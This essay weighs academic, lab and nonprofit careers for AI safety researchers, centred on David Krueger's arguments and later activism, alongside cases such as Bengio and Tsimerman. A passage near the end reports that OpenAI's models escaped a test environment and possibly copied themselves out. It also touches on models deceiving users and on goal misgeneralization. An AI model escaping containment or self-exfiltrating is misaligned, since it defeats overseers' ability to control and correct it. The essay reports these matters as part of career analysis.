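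Companies provide some of the money. They can give a group grants, computing credits or early access to a model, and they can stop if they dislike what it publishes. A growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), published in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, argues that the university's researchers need to face up to their ties to AI companies.

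A tenured professor who loses a company's support still has a job and can still publish on open-weight models. An untenured professor whose whole research programme needs one company's unreleased model is in a much weaker position, and may not be much freer in practice than an employee. A professor who wants independence is therefore better off not building a group around access that a single company can withdraw.

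### Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. At the press conference he said he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. He is on leave from Toronto, according to Tiku.

Rieger (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place for him to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. Before joining one, he had co-written a paper about "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity.

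A mathematician needs a lab less than most safety researchers do, which is the best argument against Tsimerman's move to OpenAI. Highly theoretical work is one of the things labs do least, and he could have done it in Toronto with tenure and complete freedom to publish. But it's hard to know which theorems would make real systems safer without seeing how the systems behave, and OpenAI can give him access to models that nobody in Toronto can use. Going on leave also lets him find out whether he was right to go without giving up his professorship, although most people who make this kind of move don't come back.

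### Why Chandar and Frazier stayed

Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Frazier, who works on law at the University of Texas, wrote in September that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower" as friends and colleagues leave universities for the labs. They worry most that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

They admit that people inside the labs can see more. This is the main problem with their position, since a professor who has never used the latest models may give governments advice that is months out of date. In economics, however, a lab's data may be less useful than it looks. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time, told Tiku that records of how people use ChatGPT don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker.

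The argument applies less directly to technical safety. A law professor can study liability without any GPUs, while someone studying why a frontier model deceives its users may badly need access to it. But governments also need technical advisers who don't work for the companies they regulate, and an academic who understands open-weight models well can do much of that job.

### Bengio's appeal to lab employees

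Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the founders of modern deep learning, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. One reason he gives is that this work can conflict with releasing the next model. He doesn't expect regulation to arrive in time, and thinks no company is ready to build advanced AI safely.

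For years Bengio played down warnings about AI because he didn't want to believe that his life's work could do harm, and he asks lab employees to consider whether they are doing the same. This is a fair question for anyone with a large salary and shares in the company, though people who have built careers on warning about AI also have beliefs they'd find painful to give up.

Yoshua Bengio concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in persuading people to leave the labs, since he wants them to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His argument for leaving the labs is therefore not quite an argument for becoming a professor, and LawZero may suit someone who wants independence without spending years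 on the tenure track.

The strongest objection to Bengio's advice is that if everyone who worries about catastrophe resigned, the remaining staff and any replacements would train the same models with less concern for safety. The advice works best if departures slow a company down, persuade governments to act or let people do better work elsewhere.

### Influence from inside

How much safety researchers can change a lab therefore matters to the whole disagreement. They have had some successes. Safety-minded staff have won significant computing power for alignment research at frontier labs, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* After OpenAI employees objected to the company's political activities, it gave them clarifications and commitments, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*

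In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Several senior safety staff left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team didn't get the promised computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind this October. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) relays their complaint that leaders listened carefully and promised to change, but then didn't. People who quit are more likely than those who stay to have had this experience, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

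80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at frontier labs mainly speed up AI development, and that wanting to change a company's culture shouldn't be a major reason to join one. But it considers some safety, security and governance roles there among the most valuable jobs available, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. Its article was last substantially updated in August 2024, so its judgements of particular companies are too old to rely on, but the distinction between roles still seems right.

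It is less clear how much difference one more safety researcher makes. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that labs are short of talent. *Reasons for and against* says that many more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire. Both could be true if most applicants aren't good enough.

Suppose someone would do three times as much good each year in a lab safety job as in a professorship. If the lab would otherwise hire someone 80% as good, taking the job adds 3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6 times the value of the professorship, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. The professorship might add nearly its full value, because a department running a general search would probably have hired someone who doesn't work on safety. Ignoring the runner-up's work elsewhere, the lab job adds more only if the runner-up is less than two thirds as good.

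## David Krueger's case for academia and what other safety faculty report

In 2021, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who trained in Montreal, had been leaning towards academia for more than three years and had just got an assistant professorship at Cambridge. He gave his reasons for preferring academia in *AI x-risk reduction* (Krueger, 2021), a post on an online forum where safety researchers discuss their work.

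### The 2021 argument

Krueger began with the case for industry, which is that companies offer more resources and fewer duties besides research. He also expected one of them to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), and thought people inside could influence how the company developed and used it. He called these good reasons but "far from definitive".

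His first reason for preferring academia was the number of people he could train. He guessed that a professor can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about 3. If everyone kept up that rate, one professor would grow to a group of 11 researchers after five years and 121 after ten, compared with 4 and 16 in industry.

A new professor who admits ten students in five years will have seen only two graduate by the end of that period, and most of CHAI's graduates have left academia. Krueger's figure of 10 is therefore reasonable as a count of people in training, but growth after that would be much slower than he implied.

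The second reason was personal fit. Krueger doesn't like coding much and isn't a theorist. He had far more ideas than he could pursue alone, liked the thought of spending most of his time managing people, writing and giving talks, and didn't want a boss. For someone who would rather write code all day, personal fit is a reason to choose industry.

His third reason was that a professor has a better platform for advocacy. He thought that a post at a top-20 university carries more status than a research job at a company, and that many academics see employees of big technology companies as sell-outs. He also thought that companies were unlikely to support regulation that threatened their business, and that tenure protects people better than a company contract. This reason matters most to someone who shares Krueger's political view that reducing the risk would probably take radical changes in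 how governments control AI, and activism alongside critics of big technology companies.

Krueger accepted that academia makes more sense on longer timelines. He thought it started to look like the clearly better choice within 5 to 10 years for someone starting a tenure-track job, and within 10 to 15 years for someone starting a PhD. He was pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI arrived sooner than that, and argued it might make sense to bet on having more time.

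Krueger's case for academia depends little on the value of a professor's own research. He thought most people could easily do more good by influencing others than through their own research, and that any technical research he could imagine doing would have a fairly marginal effect. He made an exception for people with a clear research agenda, a worked-out account of how it would reduce existential risk, and good reason to think they would speed up its progress a lot. Many aspiring safety researchers would put themselves in that group, perhaps too readily.

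He was willing to move anywhere in the world for a post. His cut-off was somewhere between the top 50 and top 100 universities, and he would have reconsidered academia if he couldn't get into the top 100.

### Objections to the 2021 post

Rohin Shah, the former CHAI student who had gone to DeepMind, disagreed with much of the argument. He expected to grow the field more by doing research that gave other people problems to work on than by mentoring, partly because students can get mentoring from an ordinary PhD programme. He thought early research mattered more than later research, and that he would do it better and faster in industry. He also pointed out that people in industry can donate much more. He found the argument about a public platform most persuasive.

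Krueger replied that the usual reasons for choosing industry depend a lot on personal fit and the kind of research someone wants to do, and that he had basically ignored salary. He had first written that most people he talked to would probably agree with him. After Shah said he didn't agree, Krueger revised this to say that people tended to move towards his view, and admitted he had no evidence to offer.

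Shah's career fits both views of mentoring. He learned to do research in an ordinary PhD, but CHAI already existed when he wanted to switch to safety.

Another commenter objected that a tenure-track job at a top university is much harder to get than a research job at a company. This didn't affect Krueger, who already had his offer, but it does affect most readers of his post. Someone else replied that candidates can apply for professorships and take a company job if they don't get one, since the two paths differ by only about two years of postdoctoral work. That is a good answer for people who already have a PhD, though two years is a long time for anyone with short AI timelines.

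One commenter worried that professors who study language models would do little useful research without a company's computing power, and that their only real impact would come from graduates who went to work at labs. Krueger suggested working with companies or pressing governments for money, and said he was more optimistic than most people about experiments on small, simplified problems. Open-weight models have since partly addressed the commenter's concern.

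Krueger conceded that someone inside the company that eventually builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor, but said it was hard to know in advance which company that would be. This argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because only a few companies are at the frontier and an applicant has a decent chance of picking the right one.

### After a year at Cambridge

Krueger returned to the subject in September 2022, a year into the job. He had talked to many people who were choosing between academia and industry, and still thought they overrated the labs. He had the impression that large models were clunky to work with even inside a lab, that retraining them was very expensive, and that staff mostly worked on big group projects, which he assumed leaders directed. A commenter who described conditions at DeepMind agreed about the cost and the size of the projects,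 but said that staff could usually reuse tools their colleagues had built and that leaders mostly didn't direct the projects.

He also defended academic standards. In his view, the online forums where much safety research appeared had no settled standard of rigour, so fashion and personality had too much influence over which work people admired. He thought researchers could get unusual ideas accepted in academia if they studied them rigorously. One researcher who replied had often heard that a topic was unpublishable but had rarely found this true, though it took more work to explain the idea and justify the claims. The same researcher thought computer scientists dismissed speculative work too readily and valued new algorithms too highly compared with careful tests of existing systems.

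The most important disagreement was about timelines. Krueger argued that people should consider how much they could achieve on each timeline as well as how likely it was, and that outcomes might be easier to influence on longer timelines. A commenter thought this consideration favored short timelines, because if AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on safety and each person's work will count for more. The commenter guessed that work aimed at a world with ten more years is worth about a tenth as much, because growth in the number of researchers would reduce its value twentyfold while better prospects of success would double it. Another commenter guessed that the value falls by a factor of three to five per decade.

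The size of this penalty matters a lot. Suppose AI is equally likely to transform society in 5 years or in 15, and that a lab job only helps in the first case and a professorship only in the second. With a tenfold penalty, the professor has to do ten times as much work as the lab employee to have the same impact. With a threefold penalty, the professor has to do three times as much, which someone with a group of students could plausibly manage.

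Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers the same question and doesn't find a clear advantage for short timelines. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the note as rough.

### Running the Cambridge group

Krueger was supervising seven PhD students when Michaël Trazzi interviewed him for *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (2023). He looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be pleasant to work with, then put them together to see what happened, without a single research agenda. This suits students who already know what they want to study, but someone who needs a well-defined first project might do better in a group with a narrower focus.

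According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, the group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. The fund's grantmakers supported the group partly because it was one of the first independent alignment groups in Europe, and because a professor could provide a steady supply of new researchers.

Krueger still did influential work at the time. *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds him, lists a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. This happens when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. An experiment like this needs very little computing power, so it supports Krueger's optimism about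 simplified problems.

He was much less optimistic about what technical research could achieve overall. He told Trazzi that researchers could keep getting better at alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) but probably wouldn't make it reliable enough to rule out an existential catastrophe. People would therefore have to agree not to build or use some systems, which would require support from academics and the wider public. He had written in a profile for the Future of Life Institute that technical research was unlikely to be decisive.

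### From Cambridge to Evitable

In 2023 Krueger initiated a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies and many professors signed it. He then joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a research director.

He left in early 2024, after about six months. He told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* (2026), that he had quit mainly because he couldn't continue his public outreach and because the institute's work seemed inadequate. He thought safety testing was immature and gave false assurance.

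Krueger moved to the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila later in 2024. In September 2025 he launched a blog about the dangers of future AI. In November he announced in *My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring* (Krueger, 2025) that he was hiring a chief of staff and people to run operations and communications. Evitable's mission is to inform and organise the public and end the race to build superintelligence. According to Manifund's fundraising page, *Evitable*, donations would fund communications campaigns.

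Krueger is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and isn't taking new students. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* still lists him as an assistant professor, but he wrote this year that he works on Evitable full time. He wants enforceable international limits on AI, and told Mattila that the simplest way to get them is probably to eliminate large AI data centres, recent AI chips and the means of making more.

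### How well the argument has held up

The case for a public platform has held up best. An OpenAI employee probably couldn't run Evitable, and even a government job proved too restrictive for Krueger. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment this summer, he argued that the company should have to show, with very high confidence, that no model had copied itself out. He also publicly questioned whether people should trust its investigation. His academic post probably helps him get attention. Evitable's appeal for donations introduces him as an AI professor, and the news report *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) presented him as a researcher when he warned that slowing AI down wouldn't be enough.

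However, Krueger does most of this work outside the university. The professorship gives him credibility and a job to go back to, but he needed an organisation with communications staff to run a campaign. Someone who mainly wants to campaign could join an organisation like Evitable now, without spending a decade becoming a professor.

His career is weaker evidence for the argument about training researchers. He left Cambridge after about three years, when a student who started with him in 2021 would only just have been finishing. He then spent little more than a year in Montreal before founding Evitable. This doesn't mean he neglected his students, and supervisors can keep working with them after a move. But his estimate of 10 researchers in five years assumes a professor who stays in the job and keeps admitting people. Students who choose a university for one supervisor have reason to ask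 how long that person plans to stay.

Krueger is still an assistant professor, so his career hasn't tested his argument about tenure. He has been outspoken, and has taken a year off for activism, without a permanent job. Other departments may be less tolerant, and it isn't yet clear how his will judge the time away from research.

Krueger's timelines have changed more than his reasoning. He told Mattila that superhuman AI would probably arrive within four years, and he said on the podcast For Humanity that less than five years remained to change course. By his own 2021 estimate, that is too soon for a new faculty job to be a clear win, and far too soon for a new PhD. It makes sense for someone with these beliefs to stop training students and start campaigning. If the campaign succeeded, it would also give other professors the time their students need.

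### Professors who moved to labs and nonprofits

Unlike Krueger, several established professors chose to work at AI companies. Sam Bowman, a language researcher at NYU, went to Anthropic for a sabbatical year in 2022 and stayed on. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto also joined Anthropic's safety research. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor involved in CHAI, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024.

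These moves are probably the best evidence against Krueger's case. All three already had academic freedom, students and a secure job, and still thought they could do more at a company. The pay was presumably attractive too. Their choices are weaker evidence about people starting their careers, because a professor with a strong reputation can often get a senior role and choose what to work on.

David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, led a safety team at Anthropic and then returned to the university. In January 2025 he, Krueger and others published a paper on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of society as AI replaces them in companies and governments, even if no system ever rebels. A lab has little reason to pay for research like this, since the danger comes partly from customers using its products as intended.

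Jacob Steinhardt took a third option in 2024, when he and Sarah Schwettmann started Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds open tools for understanding and testing AI systems. A nonprofit can hire experienced engineers to maintain software for years, which is hard to do with PhD students because they need to publish papers and then graduate. But a nonprofit depends on donors, and a professor who runs one has less time for students.

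Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, has changed his mind about how much researchers can do outside the labs. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls his earlier view a "bad take" and blames it partly on having worked at labs. He still thinks work that needs a lab's computing power or model access goes most smoothly inside a company. But he thinks lab staff easily come to see this as the only work that matters, and end up pursuing a narrow range of strategies. Irving now works at one of the outside organisations he is defending.

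### What professors say about the job

Few safety professors have written about their working lives. People who enjoy explaining and persuading are more likely to write such accounts and to enjoy being professors, so the accounts are a poor guide to how a typical safety professor feels about grant applications or a heavy teaching load. A candidate would learn more about these from junior faculty in the department they hope to join.

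Dylan Hadfield-Menell described his group's work on interpretability and safe agents at a panel recorded by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, then pointed to his students and told the audience to ask them for the "real story". This is good advice for anyone choosing a supervisor. Hima Lakkaraju, a Harvard professor on the same panel, said she had come to AI safety through interpretability almost a decade earlier. Her route is probably easier than being hired as a safety specialist, because colleagues can judge the work by the standards of an established topic.

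Academics seem to have become more open to AI safety. A safety researcher who discussed the risks of advanced AI with 100 to 200 of them, from undergraduates to senior professors, found that they grew more receptive over time. They were more interested in technical problems than in alarming predictions, and responded better when the researcher explained a problem without trying to convert them. A new professor who needs colleagues' votes for tenure might do well to follow this example, though it fits poorly with Krueger's hope of using the job as a platform.

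Morale is a problem in machine learning more generally. Colin Raffel (2026), in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, describes academics, often students, who come to him in despair after someone in industry has disparaged academic research. He tells them that it's no surprise when a method matters more or less at a different scale. Raffel isn't a safety specialist, but safety students hear the same remarks. His answer is reassuring for someone who wants to understand how models work in general, but less helpful to a safety researcher whose method has to work on the largest models.

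David Bau (2025), who studies interpretability at Northeastern University, thinks academia exists to create purpose "in the minds of students and in society", much as companies exist to provide value to customers. That describes well what Krueger wanted from the job in 2021. It doesn't describe people who would take whichever job let them run the best experiments. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers now feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models.
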